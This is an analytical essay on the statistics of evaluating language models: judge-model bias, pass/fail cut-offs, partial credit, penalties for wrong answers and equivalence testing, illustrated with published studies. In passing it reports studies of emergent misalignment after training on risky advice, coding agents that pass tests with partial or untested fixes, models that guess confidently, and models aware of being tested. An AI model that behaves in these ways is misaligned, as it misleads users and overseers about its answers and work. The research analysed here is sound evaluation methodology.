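Judges differ in which systems they favour, and testing more items does not average this out. Let σ²_s be the variance due to real differences between systems, and σ²_sj the variance due to particular judges favouring particular systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, reliability can rise no higher than

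σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

When judge models rated answers to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, adding more questions could raise reliability to at most 0.600 with a panel of nine judges that included weak and outdated ones, and to at most 0.798 with six current judges. Both limits are below 0.8, the conventional minimum. For pairwise comparisons, the limit was 0.986.

The pairwise advantage is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The estimate comes from only 11 systems and four judges, and when Anand excluded models from 2023, the ceiling was 0.954 to 0.974. With the six current judges, ratings reached 0.918 on one public benchmark and 0.929 on a set of items selected to separate systems well. The ceiling also depends on the rating prompt. On MT-Bench, it rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data when the benchmark's own prompt, 1–10 scale and reference answers replaced a general rubric.

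Pairwise judging also introduces *position bias*. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a preference for the second answer in its main estimate. Because the direction of the bias differs between these studies, evaluators can't apply a standard correction, but they can show each pair in both orders and average the results.

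Showing a judge model two answers in both orders does not remove a preference for long answers, because each answer's length stays the same. If longer answers win more often, the judge may be biased towards length, or the longer answers may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the comparisons alone cannot separate these explanations, and that a statistical correction for length relies on the analyst's prior assumptions. Comparisons can reveal a bias towards position, because evaluators can change an answer's position without changing the answer.

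A win is also a label, so it does not show how much better the winning answer was. Anand estimates that even with 500 items, each judged in both orders, one judge can reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points in win rate. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons was smaller, at 7 points. Pairwise results also depend on the opponent, and they don't show whether either answer is acceptable, because one answer wins even if both contain dangerous advice.

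## Cut-offs, partial credit and penalties for wrong answers

To report whether work is good enough to use, and not just which answer is better, evaluators have to set a minimum standard, decide how much credit to give work that falls short of it, and decide whether a wrong answer should score lower than no answer. Each decision can change the reported figure, and sometimes the models' ranking, even though the outputs stay the same.

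### Misaligned below 30

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when developers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples and it starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers often measure it by asking the model open-ended questions, having a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and counting answers rated below 30 as misaligned. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) used this rule to study consistency training, which pushes a model to give similar outputs to related prompts or in repeated attempts.

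The researchers first trained models on 3,000 examples of risky financial advice, such as putting emergency savings into volatile assets. They then asked the models 56 questions, including what they would do if they ruled the world, and had GPT-4o rate each answer for alignment and coherence. They dropped answers rated below 50 for coherence and counted clear refusals as fully aligned. Finally, they applied consistency training and measured the misalignment rate again.

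The misalignment rate also depends on the coherence cut-off. If training turned misaligned answers into gibberish, the cut-off would exclude them and the rate would fall.

Africa and Mani recomputed the results of 75 training runs at other alignment cut-offs. They didn't have to run the judge again because they had kept the ratings of about 509,000 answers.

| Cut-off | Runs in which misalignment fell | Average change in misalignment rate |
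|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74 of 75 (98.7%) | −1.6 points |
| 25 | 73 of 75 (97.3%) | −4.3 points |
| 30 | 73 of 75 (97.3%) | −4.3 points |
| 35 | 72 of 75 (96.0%) | −6.7 points |
| 40 | 72 of 75 (96.0%) | −6.7 points |

The effect is four times as large at a cut-off of 40 as at 20, so their conclusion that the results do not depend on the cut-off is right only about the direction of the effect.

The results at cut-offs of 25 and 30 are identical, as are those at 35 and 40, probably because GPT-4o gave nearly all its ratings in multiples of ten. If so, the cut-offs 25 and 30 both count ratings of 0, 10 and 20, and the sweep effectively tests three cut-offs instead of five. Many answers would also have a rating of exactly 30, which the rule "below 30" leaves out. Changing the rule to "30 or below" would raise the average fall from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

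Africa and Mani also infer that consistency training mainly removes borderline answers and leaves severe misalignment relatively intact, because most of the fall in the misalignment rate comes from answers rated between 20 and 40. The table doesn't give enough information to establish this. If 2% of answers were rated below 20 before consistency training, a fall of 1.6 percentage points would remove four fifths of them. If 10% were, it would remove less than a sixth. Readers need the misalignment rates before and after training at each cut-off, not just the difference between them, to tell which is the case.

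The runs in the sweep are also unusually uniform. The rate fell in 115 of the study's 160 emergent-misalignment runs, or 72%. If the 160 include the 75 runs in the sweep, the rate fell in only 42 of the other 85. The sweep is therefore weak evidence that the overall 72% would hold at another cut-off.

### Choosing a cut-off after seeing the scores

Suppose two models are equally good, and an evaluator tests each on its own sample of 200 items. If the evaluator fixes a cut-off near the middle of the scores in advance, the pass rates will differ by about 4 percentage points on average by chance, and each model is equally likely to come out ahead. If the evaluator instead tries every possible cut-off and reports the one with the largest gap, the average gap between these equally good models rises to more than 8 points.

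Choosing the cut-off with the largest gap also makes significance tests unreliable. Chance alone produces a gap of 9.8 points or more about 5% of the time when the cut-off is fixed in advance, but more than a quarter of the time when the cut-off is chosen this way. When there is a real difference, this choice tends to exaggerate it, because it favours cut-offs where chance added to the difference.

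An evaluator can search for a pass mark that separates two models without meaning to. Someone who starts with a pass mark of 6 out of 10, sees little difference between the models and then decides that 7 is "more realistic" has done this, even if 7 is a better standard.

One safeguard is to choose the cut-off on separate data. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents build web applications. Each application has several tasks, each with a list of yes-or-no criteria. A core task passes if the agent meets all the mandatory criteria and at least 80% of the task's criteria overall. An application succeeds only if it runs and every core task passes. Qiao and colleagues compared three thresholds on 30 public problems, then fixed the threshold at 80% before testing the agents on 70 other problems.

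On the public problems, the average success rate was 58.2% with a threshold of 75%, 50.9% with 80% and 44.9% with 90%. Raising the threshold from 75% to 80% had a bigger effect than raising it from 80% to 90% because tasks have only a few criteria. An agent that misses one criterion out of four scores 75%, so it can pass at 75% but not at 80%. On 86.6% of the core tasks, an agent can reach 80% only by meeting every criterion.

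Choosing the threshold on separate problems prevents the test results from influencing it. Whether an application becomes acceptable at 80% is still a judgment about what users need.

### Reporting a sweep

A sweep of cut-offs is more informative when it gives each system's pass rate at each one. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 77 everyday digital tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products. A judge model scores each component of the result from 1 to 5, and a weighted average gives an overall percentage. A task passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3.

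Huang and colleagues tested 19 main combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that lets the model use tools. The table gives the pass rate over all 1,463 runs and the number of tasks that two of the combinations passed.

| Cut-off | All runs | GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code | GPT-6 Luna in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 40 of 77 | 48 of 77 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 34 of 77 | 36 of 77 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 25 of 77 | 23 of 77 |
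| 90% | 18.4% | 16 of 77 | 11 of 77 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 8 of 77 | 4 of 77 |

The agents' overall pass rate of about a third depends heavily on the 85% cut-off, but the ranking of the combinations is much less sensitive to it. The rankings at 75%, 80% and 90% all have a correlation of at least 0.94 with the ranking at 85%. At all five cut-offs, the combination that passes the most tasks runs on either Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. The correlation drops to 0.87 only at 95%, where two combinations pass no tasks. Removing the minimum of 3 for each component would add only five passes.

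Some comparisons between individual systems reverse when the cut-off changes. In a separate test of how much reasoning effort helps, GPT-6 Sol passed 55 tasks at medium effort and 45 at low effort with a cut-off of 75%. With a cut-off of 85%, it passed 22 at medium effort and 23 at low effort. The extra effort brought more results up to a fair standard, but there is no sign that it produced more very good ones. An evaluator with only the 85% figures would see no benefit in paying for medium effort.

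An evaluator who reports a sweep should say which cut-off was the main one and when it was chosen, and should place the others between grades that the judge actually gives. A range limited to reasonable cut-offs is more useful than a wide one. For EverydayBench, a reversal at 95% would matter little to a user who is happy with work at 80%. To claim a significant difference at whichever cut-off shows one, the evaluator needs a test that accounts for the search across cut-offs, as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does by using the largest gap between two distributions.

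### Seventeenth by mean score, eighth by pass rate

GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code harness ranks 17th of 19 on EverydayBench by mean score but 8th by pass rate. GPT-6 Luna in Codex ranks 8th by mean score and 10th by pass rate.

The sweep helps to explain the first case. Eight combinations passed fewer tasks than GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code at all five cut-offs, yet at least six of them have a higher mean score. Since a mean score on a scale from 0 to 1 is the average of the pass rates at all possible cut-offs, those six must have higher pass rates, on average, at cut-offs below 75%. GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code must therefore have some very low scores. One possible cause is that output in the wrong format scores zero on every component. If 10 of the 77 tasks would have scored 80% but scored zero because of malformed files, the mean would fall by about 10 points.

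If that is the cause, the developer can fix a formatting fault that the pass rate alone would not have revealed. The pass rate is still the better guide for a user choosing between the two systems as they are.

Partial credit can also be too generous when one part of the work depends on another, because adding up points for each part treats every part as useful on its own. In one EverydayBench task, a user plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, for short-term rentals and asks for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, noted that the property must be legally eligible but didn't check the local rules. If the rules forbid such rentals, the rest of the research is no use to the buyer, even if it is accurate.

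The same problem appears on a larger scale in JoyFrontBench. On the 70 test problems, five models in one harness had a mean task score of 87.7%, but only 51.5% of their applications succeeded. In one public problem, an agent built a personal-finance dashboard that scored full marks on five of its seven tasks and two thirds on the others, for an average of 90.5%. If a user entered −5 as the transfer amount, the dashboard dropped the minus sign and asked for confirmation of a $5 transfer. After a valid transfer, the budget view didn't update.

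Requiring every core task to pass makes the success rate for applications much lower than the average pass rate for individual tasks. Individual core tasks passed 80.2% of the time. If every application had three core tasks that passed or failed independently, 52% of applications would succeed (0.802³). Exact match on five tokens rose so steeply because of the same effect.

But a product that fails the strict rule isn't always useless. Another agent drew an animated octopus playing the drums and met all six mandatory criteria. The animation failed because the octopus's arms didn't taper and the drums didn't move when struck, which left two core tasks below 80%. On the public problems, 28.6% of the failed runs with valid judgments failed only because of the 80% threshold. The other 71.4% missed at least one mandatory criterion and would have failed at any threshold. Qiao and colleagues separate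 the two groups, so readers can see how many failures a different threshold could have changed.

### Credit for progress in spatial biology

Partial credit is most attractive when almost every attempt fails. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 24 problems that require a biological conclusion from raw data, much of it on where genes are active in a tissue. In one, the agent must find which patterns of gene activity characterise the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its distant metastases. A program checks the final answer against a fixed list of terms. The three best combinations of model and harness each passed only 8 of 72 attempts.

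Diks and colleagues also wrote a rubric for each problem that gives credit for key decisions, such as choosing the right comparison or avoiding a known trap. Four judge models applied the rubrics to 792 runs. Only 47 runs (5.9%) had passed, but 725 (94.2%) of the 770 runs with valid scores from all four judges earned some credit.

Passing runs had higher rubric scores on average (72.2%) than failing runs (45.8%), and a randomly chosen passing run had a 79% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failing one. The correlation between score and success was only 0.24, partly because passes were rare. It would have been nearly twice as high with equal numbers of passes and failures, given the same gap between the two averages and the same spread of scores within each group.

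A rubric score still cannot directly replace a pass/fail label, because a given score does not correspond to a known chance of passing. Even in the top tenth of rubric scores, about two thirds of the runs failed. In the middle of the range, the pass rate did not rise steadily with the score, so a run at 55% was not clearly more likely to pass than one at 45%.

The scores also depended on which model did the work. After Diks and colleagues adjusted for the problem and the final result, some models averaged 26.8 points below the expected score and others as much as 11.6 above it. GPT-5.4 had a mean rubric score of about 63% and passed 4 of 72 attempts in the harness used for this comparison. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a mean of 46.5% and passed 8. The difference in passes is weak evidence that Gemini is the stronger model, and the difference in rubric scores is no stronger evidence for GPT-5.4.

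All four judges were OpenAI or Anthropic models, and agents running on those companies' models received the highest rubric scores. The judges may have favoured a familiar style, or those agents may have done better analysis before going wrong at the end. The agreement between judges (an average correlation of 0.93) doesn't show which explanation is right, because judges with the same bias would also agree.

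Pass labels also have faults. Diks and colleagues acknowledge that their program rejects valid conclusions they did not anticipate, and they suggest that Gemini's unusual profile may be a sign of errors in the rubrics or the answer key. They use rubric scores to find runs to examine more closely and keep the pass rate as the benchmark result. In their manual review of 75 runs, some agents had done most of the analysis correctly but chosen the wrong final target, while others had relied on general biological knowledge instead of the data.

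### Passes reached by poor methods

An agent can also pass in a way its developer would not want to rely on. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems where a fix passes if it satisfies the project's tests. For each of 47 problems, they merged successful runs into a map of known ways to solve it. They then scored every run's quality from 0 to 100, based mostly on how much it overlapped with other successful runs and how sensibly it moved between reading, editing and testing.

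Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) scored below 47. Sahoo and colleagues call these "Lucky Passes". Lucky Passes made up 0.5% of the passes by Claude Opus 4.5 and 23.2% of those by GPT-4.1.

The 122 runs are a mixed group:

- In 42, the agent repeated edits or went in circles until something worked.
- In 41, it fixed only part of the problem, and the tests did not check the rest.
- In 19, it made a quick fix and never tested it.
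- In 5, it explored at great length without focus.
- In 15, it took a valid approach that differed from the other successful runs.

These groups need different responses. When the agent fixed only part of the problem, the pass label is misleading and better tests are needed. When it succeeded by trial and error, the fix may be good, but the same method could do damage where mistakes are hard to reverse. The 15 valid alternatives are not faults, and excluding them lowers the share of Lucky Passes to 9.4%.

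That share also depends on a cut-off. Sahoo and colleagues took it from a separate pilot of 278 runs, where a score of 46.4 best separated passes from failures. That score combined the underlying measurements differently from the quality score, but they rounded the cut-off up to 47 and applied it to the quality score. Because the quality score includes a 10-point bonus for passing, a passing run counts as lucky if the rest of its score is below 37. Using separate data kept the main results from influencing the cut-off, but it gives no particular reason to think that a run at 46 is lucky and a run at 48 is solid.

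Ranking the eight models by the quality of their passing runs rather than by pass rate changes every model's position. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate, at 34.9%, but the third-highest quality. The quality order stayed the same on the 22 problems that all eight models solved, so easier problems don't fully explain GPT-4o's position. Someone who needs bugs fixed would still get more fixes from most of the others. The quality score is more useful for choosing which successful runs to train a new model on, because pass/fail filtering treats a clear solution and a lucky one as equally good examples.

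### Why right/wrong grading rewards guessing

On most tests, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under right/wrong grading it has a slightly higher expected score than "I don't know".

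"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives two reasons why language models state falsehoods. Some errors arise when a model first learns from text, because many facts follow no pattern that it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, for example, then by the paper's analysis the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but developers tune models to do well on tests that give no credit for saying so. On such tests, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

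The incentive to guess is widespread. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, that grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

It is harder to show how much of the problem these benchmarks cause, because a benchmark affects a model only through the choices of developers who want a high score. The link is more direct when right/wrong grades serve as the reward in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such rewards often make a model's confidence less accurate and increase the rate of incorrect answers in other subjects, because they don't penalise guessing.

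### The penalty that makes guessing pointless

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If a model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − k(1 − c)

This is above zero when c is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, an evaluator sets k/(1 + k) = t, which gives

k = t/(1 − t)

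With this penalty, the expected score for answering is (c − t)/(1 − t), which is zero when c = t and rises to 1 when the model is certain to be right.

In effect, t is a cut-off on the model's own confidence, and it should reflect how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. If the harm is three times the good, the penalty should be 3 and t is 0.75. Ordinary right/wrong grading has no penalty, so t is zero and a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right.

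Two hypothetical models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the remaining 40 correctly. One leaves those 40 blank, while the other guesses and gets 8 right and 32 wrong.

| t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −28 |
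| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −220 |

The models tie when t equals 0.2, the chance that a guess is right. Some multiple-choice exams for people use the same principle. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer makes the average score from guessing zero.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. They suggest stating the confidence target in the instructions. Otherwise, it is unclear whether a model should give its best guess or answer only when confident, and a low score could reflect a wrong assumption about what the evaluator prefers.

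When the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis launched its knowledge benchmark AA-Omniscience in 2025, it deducted as much for a wrong answer as it gave for a right one, which corresponds to t = 0.5. A model scores zero on such a test if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it never answers. Similarly, the guessing model's 36 points could come from 36 right answers and 64 blanks. Evaluators therefore need to report the shares of right, wrong and missing answers along with the penalised score.

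### What a penalty can and can't change

If no model ever abstains, a penalty for wrong answers doesn't change their ranking. Each model's average score is then (accuracy − t)/(1 − t), which rises with accuracy whatever the value of t. The penalized scores may look more alarming, but they add no information beyond accuracy.

With a penalty, the score also depends on how well a model judges its own chances of being right. Suppose a model is 90% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. With t = 0.75, it will answer them all and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. A model with the same knowledge but more accurate confidence would abstain and lose nothing, though right/wrong grading would rank it below the first model.

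High penalties make results depend on very few answers. At t = 0.9, one mistake cancels nine right answers, so the cautious model would have scored 50 points instead of 60 if one of its 60 answers had been wrong. Such a high penalty is appropriate if mistakes are that harmful, but it also lets one ambiguous question or error in the answer key change the ranking.

Safety tests often create the opposite incentive by rewarding refusals. The emergent-misalignment study counted a refusal as fully aligned, so a model that refused every question would have had a perfect record. Only 1.2% of the answers were refusals, too few to have much effect. Models refuse far more often in tests of harmful requests, so an evaluator also has to check that they still answer harmless ones.

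A single value of t treats all confidence above it alike. A model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer when t is 0.75. Damani and colleagues avoid this by having the model state its confidence with each answer and using a reward that combines correctness with a Brier score. If q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

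A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the model states confidence q and its true chance of being right is c, its expected reward is 2cq − q². This is highest when q = c, so the model does best by stating its true chance. It then earns c² on average, so it also gains by being right more often. Damani and colleagues report that training with this reward improved both accuracy and the reliability of the stated confidence.

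This reward can be derived from the penalty rule. Multiplied by 1 − t, the penalty rule gives a right answer 1 − t points, and a wrong answer loses t points. If the model answers whenever q is greater than t, integrating this score over t from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the reward above. The Brier version therefore suits a test whose users differ in how much a mistake harms them. An evaluator who knows how harmful a mistake is in one particular product can use the stated confidences to compute the score at the matching t.

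## Choosing which result a conclusion rests on

In the ten-item example, version B is as good as Model A if a product always uses the likelier answer, and worse if the product samples. The two conclusions differ because they concern different estimands. An evaluator therefore has to name the quantity of interest before looking for the result that estimates it. Otherwise, it is easy to choose whichever result looks better.

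### Did the model change?

A company that replaces one version of a model with another may want to know whether the model's behaviour changed at all. The average absolute change in each item's score can show this, because gains and losses don't cancel out as they can in the pass rate and the mean score. The average absolute change from Model A is 0.8 for version B and 0.6 for version C, although B has the same pass/fail labels as A and C has the same mean score. The evaluator has to compare this figure with the one from rerunning the unchanged model. If it is larger, the model changed, but the figure doesn't show whether it got better or worse.

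It is harder to show that a model has not changed in any way that matters, since a small test can miss a real difference. The evaluator first has to declare an *equivalence margin*, the largest acceptable difference. If only a decline matters, the margin is the largest acceptable loss. The data support the claim only if they rule out anything beyond the margin.

Singh calculates how many items such a claim needs when both models answer the same questions. If r is the flip rate and m is the margin, both written as proportions, the number is

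n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √r / m]²

One of Singh's examples compares GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of storing a model's weights in 4 bits. On 1,000 school mathematics problems, the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed in accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points, but 17.66% of the results flipped between pass and fail. At that flip rate, a margin of 2 points requires 2,730 problems, nearly three times as many as the test had.

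This number of problems gives an 80% chance of showing that one version is less than 2 points worse than the other when the true difference is zero. Singh describes it as the number that gives an 80% chance of proving equivalence, but equivalence also requires showing that the version is less than 2 points better. This takes a second test on the same data, and the chance that both tests succeed is only 60%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,780 problems.

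The number of questions required depends on how many labels flip, not on how hard the questions are. With a 2-point margin and a typical flip rate, the formula gives 2,164 questions for MMLU but 749 for GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. Halving the margin quadruples the number, so a 1-point margin on MMLU requires 8,656 questions.

Developers rarely state a margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a margin declared in advance. Five were reported in too little detail for a reader to assess numerically. Without a margin, readers have no standard to check the claims against, though the claims may still be true.

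A margin also applies only to the quantity it was set for, so a company that promises customers the same results as before needs one margin for accuracy and another for the flip rate.

### How often does a harmful event occur?

If a particular event matters, such as a dangerous answer, the evaluator should count how often it happens, because the average harm score can fall even as dangerous answers become more common, if the mild answers become milder. If no such events occur in a test, the scores can still help forecast their rate.

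A cut-off on a rating can define an event. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an example from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's public report on its testing of the model. A judge model rated test transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the tested model internally treated the situation as a test. Ratings from 2 to 5 meant that the evidence was weak or that the awareness was unconnected to anything the model did. Ratings of 6 or higher meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Anthropic reported the share rated 6 or higher, which was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

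The share is a better choice than the average here. If many transcripts moved from 2 to 5, the average would rise even if awareness affected no more choices than before. But the share cannot show how, or how much, awareness changed the model's behaviour, which is cheema's main complaint. A reader who wants to know whether the model would act less safely outside a test needs a different estimand, such as the difference in unsafe actions between situations the model takes for tests and similar ones it takes for real.

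An event rate also depends on its denominator. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that answers business questions from a company's data, with 150 runs in each of two model configurations, "Fast" and "Reasoning". Fast made implausible numerical claims in 3 runs and Reasoning in 16, about five times as many. But Fast gave answers based on real data in only 21% of its runs, compared with 73% for Reasoning. If all the implausible claims came from those runs, the rates per answer were about 10% for Fast and 15% for Reasoning. The rate per run is useful to a manager who wants to know how many bad figures will circulate if staff ask the same questions, while the rate per answer is useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have.

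### Which system is better?

One model can be better than another in average quality or in its share of acceptable results. A mean score is appropriate if an improvement anywhere on the scale has value, as when people edit every draft and a better draft saves them time. A pass rate is appropriate if users discard everything below a fixed standard. In either case, the evaluator should compare the models on the same items and report the difference with a confidence interval.

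Researchers who use a judge model usually want to estimate the difference that people would find between systems, but the judge's scores may be biased towards one system. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people, probably because a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

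Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small set of human ratings to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge rates system F 0.2 points above system G on average. People also rate 50 answers from each system, and the judge overrates those answers by 0.30 for F and 0.05 for G. The corrected difference is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, slightly in G's favour. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, the correction alone has a standard error of 0.16, so the evaluator can't say which system is better. An evaluator who tested only the judge's scores could have concluded that F was better, with a very small p-value.

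Kolli and colleagues separate *primary* signals, which they use to compare systems, from *diagnostic* signals, which help explain the differences. Reasoning did better than Fast on several primary signals for finance questions. In one run, its revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the reference answer. But it left out the breakdown needed to explain the change in revenue, as it did in 27 of its 30 finance runs. The total is enough for someone filling in a form, but an executive deciding how to respond to falling revenue needs the breakdown.

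### Scores for the analysis, cut-offs for the decision

The medical statisticians who object to dichotomisation think researchers should analyse the continuous measurements and apply a cut-off only at the end, when someone has to make a decision. This is more statistically efficient, and it lets people with different needs use the same analysis. For example, a bank and a games company can set different limits on the same estimated error rate, but neither can work out that rate from a report that gives only the label "acceptable".

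Applying cut-offs early is especially harmful when a decision draws on several tests. Suppose each of five independent safety tests shows an increase in risk of one standard error. None is statistically significant on its own (one-sided p = 0.16), so a table of verdicts would list "not significant" five times. Combined, the five results are 2.2 standard errors above zero (p = 0.013). An evaluator can calculate this from the estimates and their standard errors, but not from the verdicts, which would be the same if every estimate were exactly zero.

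This argument assumes that the continuous score measures the outcome of interest more finely than the label does. If the label records the event itself, such as whether money left an account, a score for how close the agent came to transferring it is only a substitute. The argument can also fail when each grade has a defined meaning, because a score change that falls between two grades may not correspond to any difference a reader could describe.

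### Shifts within a grade

Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, adopts a rule based on the meaning of grades. The study, published in May, tested whether a written profile of how a person reasons helps a language model predict that person's behaviour. Gulaya built profiles from one half of each of 14 historical autobiographies and asked about situations in the other half. Five judge models graded each prediction:

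- 1: a refusal or an off-base answer
- 2: a wrong prediction
- 3: the right area of behaviour but the wrong outcome
- 4: the right general direction
- 5: the specific outcome

Under Gulaya's rule, a change in the average grade is stronger evidence if it crosses a whole number. A rise from 1.8 to 2.4 therefore supports a stronger claim than an equal rise from 2.1 to 2.7, which stays between 2 and 3. The rule is based partly on the fact that the judges agreed more on the order of the answers than on their exact grades. Their agreement on the grades, corrected for chance, was 0.659, just below a common minimum of 0.667.

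The rule makes sense for a single grade but less for an average. Suppose five judges grade an answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, for an average of 1.8. If two of them raise their grades by one, the average rises to 2.2 and crosses a whole number. If the other three then do the same, it rises to 2.8 without crossing one. The rule treats the first change as stronger evidence, although fewer judges changed their grades. Gulaya's own data suggest that many shifts within a grade are real. When the average moved by between 0.25 and 0.5, individual judges agreed on the direction 93% of the time. The better reason to discount such shifts is that their practical meaning is unclear.

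A change from one grade to another matters only if the boundary between them matters. Moving from grade 1 to grade 2 usually means that the model stopped refusing and made a wrong prediction. When Gulaya gave the model the profile and a list of facts, the share of answers that hedged or declined fell from 41.2% to 0.4%. For the nine people the model knew least about, the average grade rose by 0.89. Some of that rise may have come from refusals turning into wrong predictions, which could make the system worse for anyone who acts on its answers. The within-grade rule is most useful when evaluators apply it to individual answers and when crossing the boundary would change what a user does.

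### Outcomes fixed in advance

A study that records labels, scores and several kinds of partial credit has many chances to produce a false positive. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 23%. Researchers therefore name a *primary outcome* before they see the results and base the main conclusion on it. They use *secondary outcomes*, also named in advance, to help interpret the primary one or to answer narrower questions. Gulaya's primary outcome was the mean grade, and the secondary one was the share of questions on which the profile helped.

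Naming an outcome in advance stops researchers from choosing a convenient one afterwards, but the study may still measure that outcome imprecisely. This happened in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI helps beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone could misuse. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a series of tasks with non-hazardous stand-ins. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

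The primary outcome was a pass/fail measure of whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, so the trial gave no evidence that AI increased completion (one-sided p = 0.76).

The trial also gave little evidence against an increase in completion with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher. In relative terms, the true completion rate with AI could have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. If a safety team had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 3 points, this trial could not have shown that the increase was within that limit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about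 a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

### Partial progress in the biology trial

Each task also had a pass/fail milestone, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial. The table shows how many people in each group reached the milestone and how many completed the task. The first three tasks listed are the core tasks.

| Task | Milestone, internet (of 76) | Milestone, AI (of 77) | Completed, internet | Completed, AI |
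|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 | 58 | 42 | 53 |
| Molecular cloning | 18 | 22 | 14 | 12 |
| Virus production | 10 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| RNA measurement | 7 | 14 | 5 | 8 |

The AI group did better on most of these measures, but none of the eight differences is statistically significant. The closest to significance is completion of cell culture (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the same comparison gives p = 0.025. That analysis estimates a different quantity because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counts them as failures, which is appropriate for measuring what happens when a group of novices gets access to AI.

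Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks into 22 steps and compared how far people got. For 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 80.9% and 96.4%, depending on the task. They conclude that measuring progress reveals effects of AI that pass/fail results miss.

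The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but weaker than "21 of 22" sounds. The steps are not independent, since someone who never starts a task misses every later step. Some early steps, such as reporting a start or requesting materials, show effort more than skill. In molecular cloning, the AI group made its first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate. The groups were also level on the registered milestone for virus production, and the step analysis used an easier intermediate standard.

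Partial progress also does not reliably predict completion. In the cloning task, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the milestone, but fewer finished. In virus production, more people in the AI group completed the task than reached the milestone, so some completed it without reaching the milestone. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for completing that task after the trial ended but before they knew which results belonged to which group. This timing helps prevent the choice of a standard that favours one group.

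They also pooled the pass/fail results from all the tasks in a statistical model that assumes AI's effects on the tasks are related. The model estimated that AI multiplied the completion rate for the three core tasks together by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), although the observed ratio was 0.79. The two differ in direction because nine completions carry so little information that the estimate depends mostly on the other results.

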